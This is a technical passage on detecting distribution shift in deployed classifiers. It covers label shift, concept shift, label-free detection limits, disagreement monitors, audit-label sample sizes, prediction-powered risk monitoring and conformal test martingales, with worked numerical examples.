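### Detecting the change as it happens

A test on fixed batches has to wait until a batch is full. Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, update the evidence after every input instead. Let a(x) be the model's estimated probability of disease, π the old prevalence and π′ a proposed new one. Under label shift, an input is more or less likely after the change than before it by the factor

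λ(x) = (π′/π) · a(x) + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π)) · (1 − a(x)).

For a rise from 10% to 15%, a patient with a(x) = 0.9 gives a factor of 1.44 and one with a(x) = 0.02 gives 0.96. The detector multiplies these factors together:

R_t = max(1, R_{t−1}) · λ(x_t).

The detector raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold. This scheme is called CUSUM, and the maximum prevents a long period without change from delaying the detection of a later one. If nobody can propose a value for π′, the detector can average over a range of values.

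Evans and G'Sell first simulated a rise in prevalence from 40% to 70%, with the threshold set for one false alarm per 500 inputs on average. The detector took an average of 28.8 inputs to flag the change, about the same as a detector given the true distributions (29.0). They then used records of 5,720 young patients with fever in Vietnam, 30% of whom had dengue, and resampled them to imitate an outbreak that raised the share to 68%. Detection was fastest with the true diagnoses or a rapid antigen test, but it also worked with the model's probabilities, which were more effective than its yes-or-no predictions.

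Assuming label shift made the detector faster when the assumption was true, but the detector did badly when the inputs within the classes changed as well. In the worst simulated case, positive cases had come to look more like the old negative ones, and the reverse. The average delay was 541 inputs, longer than the 500 inputs between false alarms when nothing had changed. The accuracy of the best classifier for the old data fell from 86% to about 34%, while the share of inputs it labeled positive fell only from 39% to 37%. The inputs had changed noticeably, since a detector given the true distributions needed an average of only 28.9 inputs to detect the change. A more general test on the same model's outputs needed 177.

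Some sequential methods avoid the assumption but lack a fixed reference. Conformal test martingales keep a running score that grows when new data stop resembling earlier data from the same stream. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tested them on simulated label shift. They could not detect a shift that came before the first input, because the distribution did not change within the stream. Even when some unshifted data came first, only a small fraction of runs detected a shift that lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

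### Telling a prevalence change from an input change

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, try to identify the type of shift without labels. They run one test on the model's outputs and another on features from a separate network trained without diagnoses. If either test finds a change, they estimate the new prevalence, resample the validation images to match it, and repeat the comparison. If the features no longer differ, they classify the shift as a change in prevalence. If the features still differ, they classify it as a change in the inputs, or as both changes if resampling removed a difference in the outputs.

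The output test and the feature tests are sensitive to different kinds of shift. When the mix of mammography scanners changed, the output test detected 25% of shifts with 250 exams, while nearly all the feature tests detected at least 80%. The output test was clearly better at detecting prevalence changes. The method, which combines both kinds of test, correctly identified prevalence changes 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. When prevalence and inputs changed together, it identified the change correctly 85% of the time with 1,000 images.

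This is real progress on the ambiguity, since a scanner that made healthy lungs look diseased would probably leave other marks on the images. But a report of "prevalence change" rests on finding no remaining difference, and a small sample or an insensitive feature can produce that result too. The experiments also created every prevalence change by resampling, which keeps p(x|y) fixed. (The paper's written definition of prevalence shift holds p(y|x) fixed instead, but its method needs the usual condition.)

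Newer estimators mostly improve the calculation but still assume that p(x|y) is unchanged. Zhang and Batista (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, adjust the estimated class frequencies after each input and outperform maximum-likelihood methods on two standard image sets. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) offers another estimator for data streams. Both make this assumption, so both would estimate a rise in pneumonia in the clinic where the model had only begun to flag more healthy patients.

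When true diagnoses are available, the second and third states in the table are easy to tell apart because TPR and FPR do not depend on prevalence. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) monitors these two rates separately. On synthetic streams and four real data sets, label shift caused no extra false alarms in a detector that updated each rate only when a case of the relevant class arrived, but it did in detectors that tracked the overall error rate.

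Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, considers developers who have only a few diagnoses but believe a specific change has occurred, such as a rise in prevalence to 15%. They fix the correction in advance. For each new diagnosis, they divide the probability that the corrected model gave to the actual outcome by the probability from the original model, and multiply the ratios together. If the original model's probabilities are right, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, however often they check. A product above 20 supports the correction over the original model, but a correction in the right direction and of the wrong size can also produce one.

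## Why does a change in the correct answers leave no trace in the inputs?

When pneumonia becomes more common, the mix of X-rays a clinic takes changes, and a test on unlabelled images could detect that change. In a pure concept shift, the correct answers change but every input remains exactly as likely as before. A detector that receives only inputs therefore does no better than chance at detecting the shift, however sophisticated it is and however much data it collects.

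### A boundary that moves

Suppose each input is a single number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The correct answer is "positive" if x is above 0.5 and "negative" otherwise, and a model has learned this rule perfectly. Then the true boundary moves to 0.6. Inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 are now negative, but the model still labels them positive. They make up a tenth of all inputs, so the error rate rises from 0 to 10%.

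None of the scores changes its distribution. The model labels half of the inputs positive, as it did before. Suppose its probability for "positive" is

p̂(positive|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−50(x − 0.5))).

At x = 0.58, the model is 98% confident both before and after the correct answers change, but its answer goes from right to wrong. Its average confidence over all inputs also stays at 97%, while its accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. The distribution of distances to the training inputs stays the same too, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the inputs would compare two samples from the same uniform distribution.

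The test for label shift fails too. The true share of positives has fallen from 50% to 40%, but the model still predicts 50%, so the formula also gives 50%. The formula's assumption fails because the negatives now include numbers that were never negative before. With correct answers for 30 random inputs, an engineer would have a 96% chance of finding at least one error, which would show that the model is no longer perfect.

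### Why no detector can do better

A detector collects a batch of n inputs and computes some statistic from them. The statistic may use the model's outputs, its confidence, its internal features, the whole validation set and even random numbers. None of these adds information about the new correct answers, because the model and the validation set are fixed and the random numbers have nothing to do with the task. Let A be the set of batches that trigger an alarm. If the inputs are independent, then

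P(alarm) = Σ p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(xₙ),

where the sum runs over all batches in A. The formula does not contain p(y|x). If only p(y|x) changes, then q(x) = p(x), every term in the sum stays the same, and

P(alarm after the change) = P(alarm before the change) = false alarm rate.

A detector with a 5% false alarm rate will still raise an alarm on 5% of batches by chance after a pure concept shift. Its AUROC for telling changed batches from unchanged ones is exactly 0.5.

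The inputs do not have to be independent, as long as the joint distribution of the whole batch stays the same. Sanderink (2026) stresses this condition in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* for models that rank company shares. Each share's data might look the same as before while the shares start to move together more closely, and a detector could in principle pick up that change.

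Comparing several fixed models does not avoid the limit, because their disagreement is also a function of the inputs. It can change only if the inputs change or if somebody retrains one of the models on recent labels. Solozobov (2026) suggests in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* that disagreement between models, without any drift in the features, may point to concept shift. But the same paper argues that no function of the inputs alone can detect such a shift, which rules this out for fixed models.

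Hinder and colleagues use time to distinguish the two kinds of change. If every labelled example has a time stamp, the inputs drift when the input x and the time are statistically dependent. Concept shift occurs when the correct answer y and the time are dependent given x. A record of unlabelled inputs contains x and the time but not y, so it is not enough to determine whether concept shift has occurred.

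The limit therefore depends on what counts as an input. If the date were part of x, an amendment to the traffic code would be a covariate shift, because no image in the validation data would have a date after the amendment. This wouldn't help in practice, since every later date is new and the detector would raise an alarm every day. Adding the quantity that changed, the version of the traffic code, would be more useful. A car that reads the current version from a digital map could raise an alarm on the day a new one appears.

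### When the inputs change slightly

In practice p(x) hardly ever stays exactly the same, so a proof that assumes equality may seem academic. The argument extends to small changes through the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of inputs:

δ = max_A |q(A) − p(A)| = ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|.

An alarm corresponds to a set of batches, so its probability cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of batches. For n independent inputs this distance is at most nδ, and therefore

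P(alarm after the change) ≤ false alarm rate + nδ.

For an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false alarm rate, a detector needs at least 0.75/δ inputs. If δ is 0.0001, that is 7,500 inputs.

A detector can come close to this minimum only if the change brings a new kind of input that the detector recognises as new. It then needs only one such input, so the delay is the time until that input arrives. If familiar inputs only become more or less frequent, the number of inputs needed grows with 1/δ². For example, if the share of night-time images rises from 50% to 51%, δ is 0.01. The bound gives a minimum of 75 images, but a standard test needs about 19,600.

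Tests that are not designed for a specific shift need even more inputs. In one simulation in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), the mean of each of 100 independent features moved by 0.03 standard deviations, which gives a δ of about 0.12. By the bound, detecting this shift takes at least seven inputs. The best possible test for it, with the old distribution known exactly, would need about 69. Tan and colleagues gave their general-purpose tests 5,000 inputs, and some versions still missed the shift in some runs.

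The bound contains no term for harm. The error rate can rise from 0 to 100% when δ is zero, and it may not rise at all when δ is large. Tan and colleagues correctly say that a detector without labels can find a change in p(x) alone or a mixture of changes in p(x) and p(y|x), but in a mixture the detector responds only to the change in p(x). If the boundary in the earlier example moved while the inputs also shifted a little, the chance of an alarm would be the same as if only the inputs had shifted.

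### What the benchmarks tested

Researchers have had trouble testing such detectors on real data. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, found 61 publications on detection without labels. Only ten described a suitable detector in enough detail to implement, and they compared seven of these on eleven real data streams. Lukats and colleagues state at the outset that such detectors cannot find a pure change in p(y|x), because the detectors use only the features. Their experiments did not test this limit, although Solozobov cites the benchmark as experimental confirmation of it.

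Those experiments could hardly have done so, because only one of the eleven streams had usable dates for its changes. D3, which trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, got the best overall score on that stream even though it missed three of the five changes. It scored well because it averaged more than 20,000 inputs between false alarms. Another detector, BNDM, caught all five changes but averaged only about 5,000.

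For the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to use indirect measures, such as the accuracy of a classifier that restarts its training after every alarm. This measure tends to favor detectors that raise frequent alarms. In one stream with 40 classes, the same class appears twice in a row so often that predicting the previous item's class is right about 90% of the time. A detector that keeps restarting the classifier scores well on that stream even if it hasn't detected any real change.

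In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating the changes themselves. They shuffled seven real data sets to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each type of change. They scored detectors by F1, which is high only if a detector catches most changes and most of its alarms are correct. ABCD(X), a detector that monitors only the features, scored 0.98 when the order of the features changed abruptly and 0.00 when one class received a new label.

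The second score had to be close to zero, but ABCD(X) also scored 0.00 when one class became rarer and 0.02 when all inputs above the median of one feature disappeared. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute the poor results on class changes to the missing labels. That explains the relabelling result but not the other two, since both of those changes alter p(x) and so could in theory be detected from the inputs. Removing everything above a median gives a very large δ, about 0.5. ABCD(X) probably missed this change because it compresses and reconstructs its inputs, and the inputs that remain are all familiar.

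STUDD, another detector that does not receive labels directly, scored 0.11 on the relabelled class. This does not contradict the proof, because information about the new labels can reach STUDD through the classifier. The benchmark's classifier keeps learning from the correct answer after each prediction, and STUDD compares that classifier with a second model trained to imitate it.

Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on 1.37 million loans from the American company Lending Club. A simple model trained on loans from 2008 predicted defaults for each year from 2009 to 2018. Four measures tracked the features, the predicted scores, and the uncertainty and confidence of the predictions. Solozobov then flipped the recorded outcomes of some loans, starting at 3% in 2009 and reaching 25% from 2013 onwards. The flips changed none of the four measures in any of the ten years. Solozobov also added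 noise to three features, with and without flipping up to 20% of the outcomes, and the flips again made no difference to the measures.

These results are true by construction because none of the measures uses the outcomes, which is why Solozobov calls them a "structural verification". They show that no labels leaked into the monitoring software. In a similar image experiment by Sanderink, pooled uncertainty scores from 10,000 images detected corrupted pictures with an AUROC of 0.955, but the AUROC was exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed.

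In the loan data, the alarm reached its "critical" level in 2011 and stayed there through 2018 even without interference, because borrowers and lending standards had changed so much since 2008. Adding noise with twice the features' standard deviation to the 2013 data raised the feature measure only from 1.89 to 1.94. An operator would have seen a critical alarm with or without the noise, and would have had no undisturbed copy of the 2013 data for comparison. Solozobov describes the fixed 2008 model as a stress test, since lenders normally update their models. But a monitor that keeps the validation data as its reference may end up with the same permanent alarm.

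### Concept shift and the error rate

The proof does not apply to detectors that have access to the correct answers, but these detectors can still miss some concept shifts. Many of them monitor the model's error rate. According to Hinder and colleagues, the connection between a model's errors and changes in p(y|x) is loose and depends heavily on the type of model. Sanderink reports that related work by Hinder and colleagues shows that no detector based on errors alone can find every concept shift.

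A variation of the earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's boundary is at 0.55 and the true boundary moves from 0.6 to 0.5. Before the move, the model wrongly labels inputs between 0.55 and 0.6 as positive. Afterwards, it wrongly labels inputs between 0.5 and 0.55 as negative. The error rate is 5% both times, even though the correct answer has changed for 10% of inputs. After such a change, the stop-sign component would miss signs instead of stopping needlessly.

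Hinder and colleagues conclude that error rates are generally unsuitable for monitoring, because they aim to detect any change in the process that produces the data. This objection matters less for an assurance argument, which makes a claim about errors. If the claim sets a limit on missed signs, the developers can count them, and a concept shift that leaves the count unchanged does not affect the claim. Unlabelled inputs are less direct evidence, because the developers have to infer both the shift and the errors from them.

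### Do the inputs usually change as well?

Defenders of input monitoring can reply that pure concept shift is rare. Events that change the correct answers often change the inputs too, so a change in the inputs could be a warning that the answers may have changed. Cerqueira and colleagues describe this as the assumption behind monitoring without labels. In *Change with Delayed Labeling*, Zliobaite (2010) had already asked when a change is detectable if labels arrive late. Cerqueira and colleagues report that the changes tested in that paper included a new mix of classes and a rearrangement of the features within one class. Both normally change p(x), so a test on the inputs could detect them before any labels arrive.

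Some events that change the correct answers also change the inputs. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, writes that detecting concept shift "inherently depends on access to labelled data" and gives house prices at the property company Zillow as an example. During the pandemic, the price of a city-centre flat could fall sharply although the flat had not changed. But the pandemic probably also changed which homes came onto the market, which a monitor could have detected. Likewise, if a fleet of cars moves to another country, the traffic rules change along with the look of the streets.

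Other changes affect the correct answers but not the inputs. Suppose a medical association lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension from 140 to 130. Doctors see the same kind of patients the next day, but a model trained on the old definition is now wrong about everyone between the two limits. Doctors may later refer different patients, so the inputs may change months after the harm began. The amended traffic code also leaves the inputs unchanged, unless the new rule brings new signs.

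Markets can also change without obvious signs. Sanderink's share-ranking model had worked well for years, but the average rank correlation between its 90-day predictions and actual returns fell to about −0.07 in 2021 and to about zero in 2024. Market volatility did not signal either failure. Pooled uncertainty scores separated the model's bad days from its good ones with an AUROC of only about 0.55, while an index based on realised returns reached 0.72.

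How well the substitute works depends on how often the two kinds of change coincide. Let c be the share of harmful concept shifts that come with a change in the inputs, d the chance that the detector catches such a change, and α its false alarm rate. Then

share of harmful concept shifts that raise an alarm = c · d + (1 − c) · α.

With d at 90% and α at 5%, this share is 82% if c is 90%, 48% if c is 50%, and 14% if c is 10%. A better detector raises d but does not change c, which depends on why the correct answers change in the particular system.

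Unlabelled data cannot reveal c, because two systems with identical input records may differ completely in how their correct answers change. Past cases with labels can help, but there are usually few of them, and they include only the shifts that somebody noticed. Even if the inputs had changed in nine out of ten past cases, a 95% confidence interval for c would run from about 55% to almost 100%. An estimate from one system is also weak evidence about another. An estimate based on economic crises would not apply to a new law, nor would one based on ordinary customers apply to fraudsters. As Solozobov points out, an attacker can keep the inputs looking normal, which would break a correlation that had held until then.

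The developers therefore have to list the events that could change the correct answers in their own system and explain why each would also change the inputs, by how much and how soon. Where the answer depends on a published rule, they can watch for amendments directly, which is more reliable than waiting for the images to change. They also need to know how often the inputs change without any harm. Solozobov cites a study by Eck and colleagues of supply-chain models in use, where every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice. An alarm from a detector like that would give almost no information about the correct answers, even if every harmful concept shift came with a change in the inputs.

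## What can be monitored with extra assumptions or a few labels?

Developers cannot tell from the inputs alone whether a change has raised the error rate. They also need either an assumption about how the correct answers depend on the inputs or some correct answers collected during use. Assumptions take less work, but unlabelled data cannot confirm them.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs requires some assumption. Unless developers restrict the kind of classifier or the kind of shift, they can work out accuracy during use only if the validation data and the unlabelled inputs together determine q(y|x), the probability of each label given an input during use. If two versions of q(y|x) fit the data equally well, some classifier is more accurate under one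 than under the other, and no number of unlabelled inputs will show which version is true.

The coughing patients from the discussion of label shift show how much the error rate can depend on which assumption holds. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia in every patient who coughs and in nobody else, and is wrong about 10% of patients in validation. The share of coughing patients then rises from 18% to 22%. If pneumonia has become more common, the error rate is still 10%. If pneumonia is as likely as before both in patients who cough and in those who don't, the error rate is 12%. If a cold is making healthy patients cough, the error rate is 14%. A method that estimates the error rate correctly in one of these cases must be wrong in the other two, because its input is the same in all three.

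The same paper proposes a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. Developers choose a confidence threshold so that the share of validation inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on those inputs. During use, they estimate the current accuracy as the share of inputs above the threshold. This works as long as the relationship between confidence and correctness doesn't change. When the boundary moved from 0.5 to 0.6 in the earlier example, the distribution of confidence values stayed the same, so the estimate would stay at 100% while the accuracy fell to 90%.

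Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input. Using labelled data from before deployment, they set a threshold on the predicted error so that most inputs above it have large errors. During deployment, they track the share of inputs above the threshold and raise an alarm when that share has clearly risen.

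The second model can be useful even if it predicts the first model's errors poorly. In tests on four data sets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but it still flagged between 40% and 90% of the inputs with large errors, and usually fewer than a quarter of its flags were wrong. The test conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers had removed certain groups from the first model's training data and brought them back during simulated use. This concentrated the errors in groups that the second model could learn to recognise.

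Amoukou and colleagues' limit on false alarms depends on the second model not wrongly flagging a larger share of inputs during use than before. They do not claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations. Relying on the absence of alarms requires a different assumption, that the second model will keep flagging the inputs on which the first model makes large errors. If a new fault makes the first model fail on inputs that the second does not flag, the flagged share does not rise.

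### Disagreement between plausible models

Another group of methods uses disagreement among models that fit the training data about equally well. These models should agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on inputs for which the training data don't determine the answer. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor based on this idea, called D3M, which works in three steps.

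First, the developers train the classifier with a last layer that produces a normal distribution over the logits for each input, instead of a single value per class. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability under this distribution.

The second step is calibration. The developers take a batch of m familiar inputs and draw many alternative sets of predictions from the distributions. For each alternative k they compute how often its labels ŷ differ from the deployed model's labels ȳ, and they keep the largest value:

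φ = max_k (1/m) Σ_i 1[ŷ_i^(k) ≠ ȳ_i].

They repeat this for many batches of familiar inputs and set the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile of the results.

In the third step, the monitor computes φ for the latest m unlabelled inputs and raises an alarm if φ reaches the threshold. For example, with batches of 50 images and a threshold of 12%, an alternative that relabels nine of this week's images would trigger an alarm. The monitor does not need the training data for this step, which helps where privacy rules forbid storing them.

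Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M with two classes. This version searches all models of a given type whose validation error is below some limit, and finds the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. The proof allows only covariate shift. If the rule that assigns correct answers is one of the models searched, a rise in the deployed model's error rate means that at least one of those models, the correct rule, now disagrees with it more often.

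D3M can still miss that rise, because it compares only the largest disagreement on validation data with the largest on new inputs. Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 5% of validation inputs, and the acceptable alternative that differs most from it disagrees with it on 10%. On new inputs, the error rate rises to 8% but the largest disagreement falls to 9%. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in such cases the detection rate stays near the false alarm rate, no matter how many inputs arrive. They recommend deploying a more accurate model, because fewer alternatives are then acceptable and the largest disagreement on validation data is smaller.

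The proof that more disagreement means more errors relies on a condition that cannot hold after any real shift. It requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs and ε is a small error rate. But by the definition of that distance, the share of inputs on which two models disagree can change by at most κ. An alarm from D3M is better read as a sign that the training data no longer determine the answers, which may or may not mean that the deployed model has become less accurate.

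The experiments used shifts known to lower accuracy. The table shows the share of these shifts that D3M detected at a nominal false alarm rate of 10%, alongside results for Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and must fine-tune models during use.

| Shift | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
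| A newer collection of CIFAR-10-style photographs | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

These are good results for such small batches. On the photographs, a test commonly used for label shift, applied to the model's outputs, detected only 12% of shifts with 50 inputs. On the heart data, D3M's detection rate with 50 inputs varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

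Nguyen and colleagues also tested a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. They trained it on records from before 2018. Its performance hardly changed in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on other age groups, performance fell and D3M detected the change, as did the other methods in the comparison.

D3M needs control over how the classifier is trained, which users of a tabular foundation model do not have. Such a model is already trained on millions of synthetic tables and, given a labelled table, predicts the labels of new rows without further training. For these models, *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes CALD, a method that needs a small set of familiar, labelled rows called the anchor.

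CALD briefly fine-tunes the model's output layers to answer correctly on the anchor and to reject the model's own earlier predictions on a batch of new rows. These goals conflict when the new rows resemble the anchor, so the loss on the anchor stays high. If the new rows differ, the model can change its answers on them without doing worse on the anchor, and the anchor loss falls further. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the anchor loss is unusually low.

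The researchers tested CALD on 14 shifts with batches of 128 rows. They counted seven as harmful because these lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. With the TabICL model and a 5% false alarm rate on familiar data, CALD detected six of the seven at least 99% of the time and the other 71% of the time. With the TabPFN model, it detected the shift in tissue slides only 19% of the time.

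Harmless shifts were harder to handle. CALD with TabICL raised an alarm on every batch of diabetes patient records, even though accuracy rose by 2.3 points. It also raised an alarm on every batch of bank marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points. That fall counts as harmless under the 4.8-point limit, but it is more than twenty times the miss probability allowed for the stop-sign component.

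The theorem behind CALD covers only extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten data sets where the researchers checked it. They also explain that a monitor that works on features cannot perfectly separate harmful from harmless shifts, because accuracy changes only when inputs move into or out of the region where the model is wrong, and unlabelled inputs do not show where that region is. They say the method does not cover pure label shift or concept shift.

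### How many labels reveal a rise in errors?

Audit labels are correct answers for a random sample of the inputs seen during use. They make these assumptions unnecessary because they can be used to detect a rise in the error rate whatever its cause, including a pure concept shift, but this requires many labels.

Suppose a model was wrong on 1% of validation inputs, and the developers want an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 2% with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If they know the old rate exactly, they need about

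n = [(1.645 · √(0.01 · 0.99) + 0.84 · √(0.02 · 0.98)) / 0.01]² ≈ 790 labels.

For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the same formula gives about 8,000. In both cases the sample would contain about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, so a model with a tenth of the error rate needs ten times as many labels. (With so few errors the formula is only approximate, and an exact test needs somewhat more.)

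The stop-sign component had a limit of 0.002 on the probability of a miss. To notice a rise from 0.001 to 0.002, the developers would need about 8,000 images that contain stop signs. If one street image in ten contains a sign, they would have to look through about 80,000 images. A map of known signs could shorten the search, but the component's own output could not, because the missed signs are in images it labelled "none".

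This calculation also assumes a single test at a planned sample size. As with window tests, daily repetition would add false alarms. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* describes a sequential method that avoids this. From the validation data, the developers compute an upper confidence bound U on the old error rate. After each new label they compute a lower bound L_t on the average error rate during use so far, using a type of bound that holds at all times simultaneously. They raise an alarm when

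L_t > U + tolerance.

The tolerance is the largest increase they consider harmless. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often and however long they check. The method requires independent labelled cases and an error measure with a fixed range, but the data may change in any way.

Detecting a small rise in errors with this flexibility usually takes more labels than one well-planned test. The average error rate over the whole period of use also responds slowly if errors rise late. If the error rate is 1% for the first 10,000 labels and then jumps to 3%, the average reaches 2% only after another 10,000. One remedy in the same paper is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. The developers then control the average time between false alarms, not the chance of ever having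 one.

A monitor of this kind also raises no alarm when it has too few labels to detect anything. To show that the error rate is low, the developers need an upper bound on the current rate. Even if they find no errors in a random sample, they need about 1,500 labels to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.2%.

### Combining audit labels with model-made ones

Labels from another model are cheap but may be wrong. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of audit labels to correct them. In its simplest form, their estimate is

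error rate = M_unlabelled + (T_labelled − M_labelled),

where M is the error rate according to the model-made labels and T is the rate according to the audit labels. Suppose the labelling model's answers imply that the deployed model is wrong on 6% of the unlabelled inputs. On the audited inputs they imply an error rate of 5%, but the true rate there is 8%. The estimate is then 6% + (8% − 5%) = 9%.

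This estimate is correct on average however bad the labelling model is, because the audit labels measure its bias. A good labelling model makes the estimate less noisy, so the sequential test can raise its alarm sooner. The guarantee on false alarms is the same as with audit labels alone.

In the experiments, each time step brought one audit label and 15 unlabelled inputs. In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the true error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 760 and the method with audit labels alone at about step 800, while a method without labels raised none. In a test where a language model began to receive harder questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the combined and audit-only methods raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530, respectively. The combined method therefore saved 30 to 40 audit labels, or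 roughly 5%. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alarm in the language test came at about step 450. The experiments all allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a safety monitor, and allowing a smaller chance would delay every alarm.

Model-made labels help less when errors are rare. With the weighting that minimises variance, Zhang and colleagues' method reduces the variance of the estimate by the fraction ρ² / (1 + n/N). Here ρ is the correlation between true errors and the errors implied by the model-made labels, and n and N are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled inputs. Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 1% of inputs, and the labelling model identifies half of those errors but also marks 1% of the correct answers as wrong. Then ρ is about 0.40. With 15 unlabelled inputs per label, the variance falls by 15%, so the developers would need about 670 labels instead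 of 790.

The deployed model can label its own inputs, but counting errors won't work then, because the model's predictions will always match its labels. When Zhang and colleagues tested this approach with a squared error based on the model's confidence, the alarm came about 30 steps earlier than with audit labels alone.

### Conformal test martingales

Sequential risk monitoring tracks only the error rate. A conformal test martingale tests a broader assumption, that the examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Independent examples from an unchanging distribution are exchangeable.

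The developers choose a score A that measures how typical an example is. The score may use the input alone or together with the correct answer. When the k-th example arrives, the test computes a p-value, which is the share of the k examples so far that have a lower score, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The test then bets against this even spread. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each example by f(p), where f is a betting rule that averages to 1 over the interval. One such rule multiplies the capital by 1.5 when p is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. If a change in the data pushes 80% of p-values below 0.5, the capital grows from 1 to 20 in about 16 examples. If nothing has changed, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

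The changes the test can detect depend on the score. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, constructed a large change that leaves the p-values evenly spread. The input x and the answer y are both numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, so for any given x, y scatters around x/2. The score is the exact probability density of y given x. After 10,000 examples, the average of x jumps from 0 to 20 and the average of y from 0 to 10. Since 10 is half of 20, y still scatters around x/2 as before, the scores keep their distribution, and the capital does not grow. In a comparison where both averages moved only from 0 to 2, y no longer scattered around x/2, and the capital rose above 10²⁵⁵.

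This undetected change is a covariate shift, with p(y|x) fixed, so it is not an example of a hidden concept shift. The predictions also remain valid after the jump, since the intervals still contain y with the stated frequency, and they are no wider than before. A simple test on x would have detected the jump almost at once, but it would have raised an alarm about a change that did not harm these predictions.

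The predictions stay accurate because they come from the true relation between x and y, which still holds at x = 20. A network trained on inputs near 0 would have no training data around x = 20 and would probably make larger errors. A score that uses the correct answer could then detect the change.

Scores computed without the correct answer offer no such protection. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), Hallberg Szabadváry trained a classifier on handwritten digits and used its maximum softmax probability as the score. He then replaced each digit in the stream with a handwritten letter that had almost the same score. The capital behaved as it had with digits, even though the classifier could only answer with digits and was therefore wrong about every letter. When he chose letters without regard to their scores, the capital grew exponentially, so the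 test would probably detect an accidental change of this size. However, an attacker who knows which score the test uses could design a change that it misses.

The paper also shows how to divide a change into a visible and a hidden part. Let P be the old distribution, T the new one, and Q* the distribution closest to T that has the same scores as P. With D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ,

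D(P‖T) = D(P‖Q*) + D(Q*‖T).

No test based on that score can detect the first term on the right, and the second term equals the difference between the old and new score distributions. The first term is zero if the score is the ratio of the new probability density to the old one, but developers can use that ratio only for a change they can describe in advance.

### Late, selective and wrong labels

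Correct answers often arrive late; a bank, for example, may wait a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured the effect of such delays with a monitor that trains two classifiers to tell recent examples from reference examples. One receives only the inputs, and the other also receives the correct answers. If the second does no better than the first, p(y|x) has probably stayed the same.

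The monitor detected a change in p(y|x) after 1,300 examples when labels were immediate, after 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 examples late, and after 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 examples late. Detection was delayed by exactly as many examples as the labels were, but detection of input changes was unaffected because it needs no labels. If a bank makes 1,000 decisions a month and labels arrive a year late, a rise of one percentage point in the error rate causes about 120 additional wrong decisions before the first relevant label arrives.

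Even labels leave some ambiguity. When the recent inputs barely overlap with the reference inputs, Oda's monitor reports that the two are incomparable, because it has too few similar inputs on which to compare the answers.

Delay also causes bias when its length depends on the outcome. A default can become known in the second month of a loan, but full repayment is certain only at the end. If the bank counts only the outcomes it already knows, its recent loans will seem to default far more often than they do. It can avoid this by waiting until every loan in a group has run for the same length of time, but this makes the delay longer.

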